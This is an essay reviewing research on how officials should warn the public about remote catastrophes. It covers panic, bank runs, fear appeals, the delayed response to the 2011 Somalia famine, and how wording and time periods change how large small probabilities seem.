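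False reassurance also reduces trust. The US Army maintained that destroying its old chemical weapons could not release any chemicals into the environment. After mustard gas and sarin escaped, it said nobody nearby had been in danger. University of Arizona researchers found that many people didn't trust the Army's promises, and Clarke worries that these people may not believe its warnings if there is a dangerous leak.

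Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive", which seems right, because they chose cases that illustrate it. Nobody has counted how often officials stayed silent for fear of panic, or how often silence did no harm. But officials who cite panic as a reason for secrecy have weaker evidence than Clarke and Chess do, because researchers have looked for the panic these officials predict and seldom found it.

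### Bank runs, hoarding and needless evacuations

Defenders of secrecy can reply that the public can do damage without a stampede, and bank runs are their best example. A bank with 100 depositors who have $1,000 each might keep $20,000 in cash and lend out the other $80,000. The loans will be repaid in full over time, but the bank would get only $50,000 if it had to sell them today. Everyone's money is safe unless too many people try to withdraw it at once. If all 100 do, the bank can raise only $70,000, so the first 70 people in the queue get all their money and the last 30 get nothing.

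A depositor who expects others to rush to withdraw their money has good reason to do the same, even if the rumour that started the run was false. Depositors who are each acting sensibly can therefore ruin a sound bank. Some sociologists, including Neil Smelser, have called this panic. Smelser defined panic as collective flight based on a "hysterical belief", but the belief that the bank will run out of money is correct once enough people hold it.

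Hoarding works in much the same way. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, American drivers kept their tanks as full as possible in case the pumps ran dry. If 10,000 drivers each keep an extra five gallons in the tank, they take 50,000 gallons out of the pumps without driving any further. The newsletter The Systems Thinker blames the crisis on fear of running out rather than actual scarcity. But it also mentions that less petrol was available than before the oil embargo, so the hoarding probably made a real shortage worse.

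After somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, people mobbed doctors' offices for the antibiotic Cipro. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner said that the public was panicked and that "they're right to be". If they were right, it wasn't panic as researchers define it, but the rush for Cipro could still have left too little for people who had been exposed.

Market reactions are harder to classify. If officials reveal that a town may flood within 30 years, house prices there will probably fall. Much of that fall corrects prices that were too high because buyers didn't know about the danger. The sellers lose, but the next buyers avoid the same loss, so officials shouldn't count the whole drop as a cost of disclosure. Prices may also fall too far if owners hurry to sell before their neighbours do, and this extra fall resembles a bank run.

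Most evacuations that turn out to be needless are just false alarms, and Regnier's hurricane figures showed that people can't get out in time without some of them. People who leave an area that was never at risk can slow the traffic for those in more danger, but they are being cautious with poor information. The blood donors who stayed away in the early years of AIDS were closer to groundless fear, and they needed a better explanation.

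So officials would do better to ask whether the news gives an advantage to whoever acts first. It does if people want something scarce, such as cash, petrol or a drug. Briefly delaying the announcement to secure supplies, or guaranteeing deposits, can remove the reason to rush. News of a possible catastrophe decades away usually gives no such advantage.

### What fear does to behaviour

Psychologists and communication researchers have studied fear mostly through "fear appeals", messages that try to persuade people by describing what will happen if they ignore the advice. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is one of the best-known theories of how these messages work. It has the following steps:

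1. People judge the threat: how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider what they can do. They ask whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated.
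4. If either answer is no, they try to control the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or dismiss the message as exaggerated.

According to the model, frightened people who see no way out tend to avoid thinking about the danger, which is nearly the opposite of the panic officials fear.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and other theories by combining the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who had received a frightening message with those of people who had received a milder one or none.

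The average effect was d = 0.29, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group (with no effect, this would be 50%). Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't, which supports a weak version of Witte's theory, that efficacy helps. The results don't support a strong version, that fear without efficacy does harm, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

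Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison (d = −0.05). An official who wants people to act therefore has little to gain from exaggerating.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) read the evidence less favourably. In *Threatening communication*, they accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, not just intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). This is a cleaner test of Witte's model than comparing studies that included efficacy statements with studies that didn't, but six studies are very few.

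A later synthesis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and examined the two kinds of efficacy separately. Messages that told people the recommended action was effective had a larger effect (0.35) than messages that didn't (0.18). Telling people they were capable of the action had no detectable added effect, but this result is weak because only one of the 84 papers had varied the two kinds of information independently. The synthesis also isn't an independent check on the 2015 one, because Albarracín worked on both and they share many studies.

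### Dangers that one person cannot reduce

About 80% of the messages in the 2022 synthesis were about health, and they typically recommended something a person could do alone, such as using a condom, quitting smoking or getting a tetanus injection. If frightening messages are effective mainly because people believe the recommended action works, an honest message about a remote catastrophe should be less effective, since no one can, for example, deflect an asteroid alone.

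The few relevant results point weakly in the same direction. Messages about the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. But only 11 comparisons involved environmental or social messages, and once Bigsby and Albarracín adjusted for other differences, the environmental messages did no worse than messages about dental hygiene. A 1965 experiment by Powell, included in the 2015 synthesis, compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The threat to the family had a large effect (0.84) and the threat to the nation almost none (0.01), but with fewer than 30 men in each comparison, this is at most a hint.

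Messages that cast doubt on the recommended action still had a positive average effect (0.23, from 17 comparisons), which is somewhat reassuring. People who heard that a precaution might fail didn't generally do the opposite. But they at least had a precaution to consider, and about four in five samples in the 2015 synthesis measured the outcome on the day people saw the message, so we can learn little from them about how people live for years knowing about a danger.

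Officials could describe what institutions can do. For instance, a space mission might deflect an asteroid if governments paid for it early enough, and individuals could help by supporting the spending. This would be honest, and it might give people a reason not to ignore the risk. Neither synthesis tested whether confidence in a government's response has the same effect as confidence in a vaccine. It may well not, especially among people who distrust the government.

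### Advice for the very worst cases

In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied how to talk about global catastrophic biological risks, such as a pandemic severe enough to change the course of civilisation. In 2017 they interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, including biologists, historians of plague, public health specialists and people who study existential risk. They also interviewed some of the people who first warned the public about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change.

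The experts disagreed about what the danger was. Most thought first of natural pandemics like the Black Death or the 1918 influenza, while others thought an engineered pathogen was more likely to do permanent damage to humanity. Many argued that preparing for ordinary outbreaks would also help with the worst ones. A minority objected, and one compared this approach to treating a major hurricane like a rainy day in Florida.

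Schoch-Spana and colleagues' main recommendations were:

- Say "pandemic", which people understand, and connect the risk to current events.
- Present the problem as solvable and, where possible, name specific steps that would reduce it.
- Use middle-of-the-road scenarios that are grave but manageable, and avoid the most extreme ones.
- Point out benefits that arrive even if the catastrophe doesn't, such as better control of everyday disease.

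The second recommendation fits Witte's model and the meta-analyses well. The others rest mainly on the experience of people who had tried to raise an alarm. The researchers didn't interview a sample of the public or test messages on one, so the study doesn't show whether the advice works.

The advice is also meant to win attention and money for reducing the risk. Someone who wants to inform people might reject part of it. "Pandemic" is easy to understand, but it may lead people to picture influenza when the speaker means something much worse. Leaving out the extreme scenarios because they make people fatalistic also removes the reason for the warning.

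## Why do warnings about slow dangers so often lead to no action?

People often respond to a warning about a slow danger by doing nothing, so officials who fear panic may be preparing for the wrong problem. In one well-documented case, the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, the forecasts were public and correct, but governments paid for a large relief effort only after people had begun dying in great numbers.

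### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

Two bodies watch for famine in Somalia: the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Nur, Busili and colleagues, in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, list the warnings they issued. The main ones were these:

| Date | Warning or event |
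|---|---|
| August 2010 | After good rains, forecasters warn that a poor next season could reverse the gains |
| 2 November 2010 | FEWS NET advises that helping people protect their livelihoods now could soften the blow |
| 26 January 2011 | FSNAU reports failed crops and a severe shortage of water for people and livestock |
| 21 March 2011 | Both bodies warn that extreme food insecurity is likely |
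| 6 May 2011 | FEWS NET reports that the April rains have been poor |
| 20 June 2011 | FSNAU reports record food prices after two poor rainy seasons |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two areas |
| 3 February 2012 | The UN declares the famine over |

The March warnings specifically mentioned famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, Bailey counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings in the year before famine was declared. Donors' contributions stayed roughly flat throughout that year. They had given $309 million by 20 July and $625 million a month later, so more money arrived in that month than in the previous seven.

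According to FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* (2013), the emergency killed about 258,000 people, including 133,000 children under five. According to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*, deaths began to rise in late 2010 and reached about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011. At that rate, roughly 80,000 people died between the start of May and the declaration.

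The declaration came late because the UN can't declare a famine until people are already dying of it. Under the international scale for food crises, an area is in famine only if people face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and more than 2 in every 10,000 people are dying each day. In a district of a million people, that death rate means more than 200 deaths a day, compared with about 70 in a typical season in southern Somalia. NASA, by contrast, sends out an asteroid notice at a 1% chance of impact. Donors had not agreed on a point at which they would release money based on a forecast alone.

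### Why each official waited

For governments as a whole, acting early was probably cheaper. Bailey cites estimates for two drought-prone areas nearby. In Wajir, Kenya, early help, such as buying livestock before the animals weaken, would cost $85 million per drought, compared with $257 million for a late emergency response. In southern Ethiopia, early help would cost $209 million and a late response $1,614 million. By the C/L rule, early help pays for itself once the chance of an emergency is above 33% in Wajir (85/257) and 13% in southern Ethiopia (209/1,614). These thresholds would be higher if early help only reduced the emergency rather than preventing it, and lower if the calculation included the lives saved.

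The official who approves the money has personal reasons to wait. If the official releases it early and no crisis comes, colleagues can trace the apparent waste to one person, whereas many donors share the blame for acting too late. Even if early money prevents a crisis, the official gets little credit, because it is hard to prove that there would have been one. An aid worker told Bailey that agencies were asking officials "to put their jobs on the line".

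An example with invented numbers shows how far this can raise the threshold. Suppose the official loses 10 points for wasting money, loses 2 for failing to prevent a crisis, and gains 1 for preventing one. If the probability of a crisis is p, paying early is worth p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10, and waiting is worth −2p. Paying early is better for the official only if p is above 10/13, or about 77%. At a probability of 50%, the official would wait, even though the government would save money by acting.

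Slow onset makes waiting even easier, because a drought, unlike an approaching hurricane, doesn't force a decision within hours. Suppose the possible saving in southern Ethiopia, about $1.4 billion, shrinks evenly to nothing over 11 months. Each day of delay then costs about $4 million, but by tomorrow it may have rained or another donor may have paid, so delay doesn't look like a serious mistake on any single day.

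Aid agencies had similar reasons to wait. At one, local staff were slow to raise the alarm because they wrongly thought an emergency response would put them over budget. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, was formally the "provider of last resort" for food aid, although it had withdrawn from the area in January 2010. The group of agencies it led seems to have held no meetings in the last five months of that year (Bailey 2013, *Managing Famine Risk*).

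Ministers could have overruled cautious officials, but they had little to gain. Voters may object to spending on a crisis they can't see, while a minister who waits can later take credit for a rescue. Television coverage gives ministers a reason to act, but broadcasters need something to film. One charity struggled to get a reporter to Niger before the 2010 food crisis because there was no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to show. When coverage of another emergency grew quickly, a minister's office told staff to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon".

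Delay was only part of the reason for the 2011 famine in Somalia. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the famine area and had banned the World Food Programme. Under American law, aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group, and funding for the region halved between 2008 and 2011. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, call the war the main reason a food crisis became a famine. Some analysts think earlier funding might not have prevented the famine, because so few agencies could reach the people at risk.

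But donors also responded too slowly to accurate warnings that year in Kenya and Ethiopia, where they had governments to work with. And they can move quickly when they have a political reason. By 2003, Ethiopia had become an important ally in the war on terror, and donors responded to its food crisis that year much faster than they had to the one in 2000. These comparisons support Bailey's account of people's motives, though it is less certain than the funding figures because it rests partly on aid workers' descriptions of donors.

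### How public attention rises and falls

If ministers respond to coverage, it matters how long the public stays interested in a danger. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in an essay called *Up and Down with Ecology*. It has five stages:

1. The problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event brings it to public attention, and people are confident that society can solve it.
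3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and some other issue reaches the second stage.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the height of interest usually survive.

A slow danger may stay at the first stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle for decades because no single event makes it news. Even if a warning makes news, the public may lose interest long before anyone can complete the remedy. But a few months of attention can have lasting effects if someone uses them to set up an office with a budget, since institutions can survive after interest fades. Downs was describing American politics, though, and didn't test the cycle against data. He also expected the environment to hold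 people's attention longer than most issues.

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that individuals have a similar limit, a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat should reduce their concern about old ones. Some studies found that concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the economic crisis that began in 2008.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Their views of climate change had hardly changed. Three of four measures of its seriousness showed no significant change, and the fourth, the threat to "you and your family", fell by an average of 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid. Yet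 the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes other studies with conflicting findings on whether people worried less about climate change during the pandemic. Gregersen and colleagues found a small drop in concern in Norway, while Stefkovics and colleagues found a rise in several European countries. Sisco and colleagues compared several countries and suggested a way to reconcile such findings. People paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, but they didn't necessarily worry less, and in some places they worried more.

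This fits the British results, though Evensen and colleagues mostly asked whether climate change was real and serious, which measures belief more than worry. People can keep believing that a danger is serious while rarely thinking about it. Surveys may then show steady concern about a slow danger while ministers, who watch the news, feel no pressure to act.

### Catastrophes that people have never experienced

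Most people have never lived through a catastrophe like the one a warning describes. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking a region each year. About 74% of such regions (0.99 to the power of 30) will go 30 years without one, and people there who judge by those years will treat the risk as zero. In the other regions, people who judge the same way will have seen at least one disaster and will think the risk is more than three times as high as it is.

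In an experiment published in 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev asked people to choose between gambles. Some read the exact odds, and others had to learn them by drawing sample outcomes. The second group gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many of them stopped before they had drawn one. A warning from experts gives people the odds in words, which should help, but people also weigh it against years in which nothing happened.

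Living through disasters may not make people much more likely to act on warnings. People who have been through floods or heatwaves tend to see climate change as a more serious threat, but Błaszczyk and Dyczek note that the average effect is small and doesn't always change what people do. In Somalia, emergencies were so common that a new warning hardly stood out. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year".

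### What vivid messages change

Vivid messages might make up for people's lack of experience with a danger. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one intervention or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Others made climate change feel closer in time and place, or asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future.

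The gloomy messages had the largest effect in the study, making people 12.1% more willing to share climate information on social media. They can't have raised belief in climate change by much, because the intervention that raised it most, making climate change feel closer, did so by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who already doubted climate change, the gloomy messages reduced support for climate policies.

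The researchers also measured a behaviour that took effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, including the letter, which had raised policy support the most (by 2.6 points), and the gloomy messages.

People may have felt that a few trees were futile against so large a problem, or they may have run out of time or patience, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for length, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy messages weren't among them. Half of all participants completed every page, which limited the room for improvement. The trial is good evidence that gloom doesn't make people try harder, but only weak evidence that it discourages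 them. The 2015 synthesis of fear appeals did not find that they backfire in this way.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried a more personal approach with 1,654 American parents. One group read a factual report about two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. A second group read about the same futures in a letter from an imaginary person living in 2050. For the third group, an AI model wrote the letter as if it came from the parent's own child, using the child's name, age and location.

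Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither made them more afraid or more motivated to act. Support for a package of climate policies differed between the groups by at most 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also gave each parent a 50-cent bonus to keep or donate to a tree-planting charity. Parents who had read a letter were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to donate. That difference could be due to chance, though the true increase could be as large as about 10 points. Letters from a parent's own child were no more effective than letters from a stranger.

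The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which may have offset some of the benefit of empathy. The analysis left out the 31.7% of parents who hadn't opened both scenarios. More parents seem to have dropped out of the letter groups than the report group, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

### From worry to action

*Credible Threat* found that people who felt more threatened by a pandemic or climate change were also more likely to support government spending on research to reduce the risk. But people can worry, or tell a survey that they support a policy, without giving anything up. To act, a particular person has to spend time or money, or risk a career, usually when something else is more pressing.

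*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) identifies three obstacles to individual action: the danger doesn't seem relevant to people, it seems far in the future, and they doubt that anything they do will matter. People are also poor judges of which actions matter, and favour recycling over flying less, although recycling achieves less. Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 interventions against these obstacles on 7,624 American adults. Although the title refers to action, the main outcomes were what people intended to do and how much they thought it would help. The tree-planting results suggest that intentions are a poor guide to effort.

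For institutions, the obstacle is more often that no particular person has to decide. Bailey discusses a proposal to make one named person in each lead agency responsible for responding to warnings, and to dismiss them if they fail to. NASA's Planetary Defense Officer has a similar role for asteroids, but without the threat of dismissal. Bailey likes the idea of individual responsibility but worries that people who face only penalties would overreact to every warning to protect themselves, so Bailey would also reward good early decisions.

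Bailey also wants donors to agree in advance on what they will pay for at each stage of a crisis. They would start with "no regret" measures, which are useful even if the crisis never comes, and release larger sums when agreed triggers occur, such as a failed rainy season. An official who follows an agreed rule is less likely to lose their career over a false alarm. Forecasters could help by predicting deaths as well as rainfall and prices, because donors respond to deaths. One donor told Bailey that the February 2011 warning of a severe crisis if the rains failed was "not useful to unlock resources".

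Preparation of this kind has sometimes worked. For the 2012 food crisis in the Sahel, the World Food Programme opened a supply line six months before the peak, using a fund for buying food in advance. But governments will probably resist rules that take away their control over spending, and *Five levels of famine prevention* notes that money for a future emergency still competes with the needs of people who are hungry now. In southern Somalia, even an automatic payment in March 2011 would not have lifted the ban that kept the World Food Programme out of the area where people were about to starve.

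## How should a small and uncertain probability be stated?

The way officials express the probability of a remote danger affects how likely people think it is. A danger with a 1% chance of striking each year has about a 26% chance of striking within 30 years. An official could use either figure, or call a disaster this year "very unlikely".

### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "very likely" above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of these words on almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. In every sample, the estimates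 were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so participants overestimated small risks.

In Budescu's study, some participants had the IPCC's table defining its probability terms, while others saw the numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates were closer to the intended meanings and agreed more with each other. Even so, fewer than half of their estimates for any term fell within the official range. Budescu recommends always printing the numbers with the words and changing the ranges to fit ordinary usage.

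Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change how they state probabilities. N. H. Ravindranath argued that no change was needed, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since someone who misreads "very unlikely" as 25% has no reason to object.

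Vague phrases can cause more alarm than precise ones. LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Lost in the "Realm of Possibility"*, asked 3,207 people to choose between two options and varied the wording used to describe the risk. Phrases such as "within the realm of possibility" made the risk seem much greater than other wordings did. Such a phrase means only that the event isn't impossible, so readers have to guess the probability. An official who uses one to sound cautious may frighten people more than by saying "1%".

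Numbers had problems too. When LaCour and colleagues wrote the odds as "1 in X", people saw less risk as the stated probability rose. They may have been reacting to the size of X, so that 1 in 10,000 seemed riskier than 1 in 100, but this is only a guess. With percentages, perceived risk didn't rise steadily with the probability either.

According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, speakers tend to use stronger probability words for more serious events, and listeners expect this and discount what they hear. A fixed scale like the IPCC's stops the speaker from exaggerating, but listeners may still discount the words and so underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. This would counteract the tendency to read small probabilities as larger than they are, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger for catastrophes.

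### "Unlikely", "a small possibility" and "99% safe"

Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities but draw attention to different things. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" in an experiment with 481 British residents (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). On average, people took the first to mean a 24% chance and the second a 19% chance. But when asked to complete a sentence about a flood with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason it wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

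"Unlikely" also made scientists seem divided. Of those who read it, 48% thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". This may be because people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure. In an earlier computer game, players were also less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that there was "a small probability" of one. But in another of the experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, the wording made no difference to how concerned the 802 participants felt.

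"99% safe" and "a 1% chance of disaster" describe the same risk, but the first directs attention to safety and the second to the disaster. Psychologists call this effect attribute framing. The wording also affects how large a change seems. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the risk, but a change from "99% safe" to "98% safe" sounds like almost nothing. The first international notice about the asteroid 2024 YR4 gave both the chance of impact and the chance of a safe pass, which is probably the fairest solution.

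### Several causes, one risk

When a report lists the ways a catastrophe could happen and gives a probability for each, the catastrophe can seem less likely overall. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites. Some read only this total, some also read the names of seven kinds of flea that spread the infection, and some read the names with a probability for each, such as 8%. People then rated the likelihood of infection on an unnumbered scale, scored from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56 with the total alone, 61 with the list of fleas, and 48 with the list and its probabilities.

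Adding a cause could lower the perceived risk even when it raised the actual risk. In another experiment, people read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of users through one protein. They thought headaches were less likely when they also read that it caused them in a further 0.001% of users through another protein.

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, re-examined the data and found that most people answered close to the true total, but a minority gave very low answers that pulled down the average. In a repeat of the flea experiment, some participants averaged the separate probabilities instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect. Practising a similar sum beforehand also removed the effect.

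The same mistake could matter for remote catastrophes, although their probabilities are typically far lower than these totals. Suppose a disaster could happen in six ways, with probabilities of 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. If no two can happen together, the total is 2%. A reader who averages them gets about 0.33%, which could seem too low to act on. Officials can guard against this by repeating the total beside the list and saying that it is the sum.

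### The period a probability covers

A probability means little without a period. If a disaster has a probability p of striking each year, and the years are independent, the chance of escaping it for n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
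| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |

Stating a risk over a longer period can make people take it more seriously. In a 1978 study, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the risk of an accident on a single car trip and others the risk over a lifetime of driving. Those who heard the lifetime risk were more inclined to wear seat belts. Officials could choose a period to make a risk seem larger or smaller, so it is better to use one that matches the decision, such as 30 years for someone taking out a mortgage, and to use the same period for every danger they compare. A risk of "10% this century" sounds worse than one of "1% a year", but it is only about a tenth as likely to happen in any one year.

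The formula fails when the years aren't independent. The 1.3% chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth applied to one day in 2032, so it did not build up year after year. The formula also overstates the long-term risk if nobody knows whether the danger is real. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The risk in the first year is then 1%, which the formula turns into 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century. The correct figures are about 23% (half of 45%) and 43%. They are lower because each quiet year is some evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

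### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may hesitate to say how uncertain a figure is for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, on how stating uncertainty affects trust. In the first, participants read an estimate, such as that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. One group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and another read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague statement.

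Across the four online experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number (d = −0.15) and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. Vague statements reduced both (d = −0.55 and −0.21). In the fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate didn't reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They also gave British participants a forecast that about 591 people a day would die of Covid in the coming week, and showed some of them a range of 371 to 1,081. This wide range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*,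 Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, though most of the studies had used fictitious communicators.

Admitting uncertainty early may even protect trust if the estimate changes later. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports this finding from an experiment in which 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement about a vaccine's safety.

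The evidence is good for ordinary statistics, but remote catastrophes are harder. The top of the range for Covid deaths was about three times the bottom, whereas experts may put the chance of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%, a fifty-fold difference. Readers may conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows anything. The reason for the uncertainty may also matter. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly reduced it (d = −0.12).

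### Computed and subjective probabilities

Ranges for catastrophes can be this wide because many of the probabilities are subjective. People who compute a probability from the same data should get about the same answer, as the three asteroid centres did, but people's degrees of belief can differ widely. A subjective probability still has a definite meaning. Someone who gives a disaster a 2% chance should think it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 2 red balls and 98 white ones.

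Small subjective probabilities are very hard to check. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, we can check whether about one in ten happens. But suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. The chance of this result is 37% if the expert is right, and 90% if the true probability of each disaster is 0.1%. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the expert exaggerated the danger. For a single catastrophe that has never happened, there is no such record to check the estimate against.

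### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts often have nothing from which to compute a probability, so they state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the evidence, as the British ecosystem assessment did. The US standard for analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203, tells them not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

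British and American analysts also have fixed scales of likelihood, which differ from the IPCC's:

| Scale | "Unlikely" | Lowest term |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | below 33% | "exceptionally unlikely", below 1% |
| US intelligence | 20% to 45% | "almost no chance", 1% to 5% |
| UK intelligence | 25% to 35% | "remote chance", up to 5% |

The intelligence scales suit events that may well happen, like a coup or an invasion, but are too coarse for remote catastrophes. An American analyst would describe both a 1% and a 4% chance of disaster as "almost no chance", although the expected loss is four times as great at 4%.

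Low confidence in an estimate is a good reason to pay for more research, because new evidence could change the estimate a great deal, but it is not a reason to lower the probability. Suppose three estimates of a danger, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, seem equally plausible. The middle one is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, and officials should use the average when they compare the cost of telling people with the expected benefit.

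### Should experts publish their subjective probabilities?

Experts sometimes give numerical probabilities for events that have never happened, as AI researchers do for human extinction. One argument for publishing the numbers is that experts would otherwise usually use a word, which readers would turn into a number of their own. Two experts who both call a catastrophe "unlikely" may mean 0.1% and 5% without anyone noticing that they disagree. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, point out that words can't express fine differences in probability and help speakers save face. Other people can compare a number with a threshold, question the reasoning behind it, and see whether the expert has changed it a year later.

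The case against giving a number is that it looks more solid than it is. A 2% chance from a survey of opinions looks just like a 2% chance from an orbit calculation. The choice of experts can bias a survey's result, because people who worry about a danger may be more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Summarizing the answers as one figure can also mislead. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.1%, and a newspaper could accurately report either.

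These are good objections to publishing a single average, but they are weaker objections to publishing the estimates with an explanation. Officials could write, for example, "We asked 40 specialists how likely this is by 2050. Half of them gave answers between 0.2% and 3%. These are judgements, because nobody can calculate the probability." Some newspapers would still print only the 3%. But officials who keep the estimates secret still have to rely on some view of the probability when they decide what to do, and outsiders cannot challenge it.

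## Do warnings that do not come true destroy trust, and do experts hold back because of it?

Warnings about unlikely dangers usually do not come true, even when the stated probabilities are correct. If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty independent dangers a 5% chance of occurring, on average nineteen will not occur, and there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that none will.

Listeners may still wonder whether the forecaster exaggerates. Compare a forecaster whose dangers really do strike 5% of the time with one who says 5% when the true figure is 0.5%. The chance of ten non-events in a row is

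0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 for the accurate forecaster, and 0.995¹⁰ = 0.95 for the exaggerator.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.63, so after ten non-events the accurate forecaster is 0.63 times as well supported as the exaggerator. Someone who began undecided between the two should give the accurate one a 39% chance of being right, down from 50%. It takes about 50 non-events to make the exaggerator ten times as well supported, and a single disaster would cancel out all 50.

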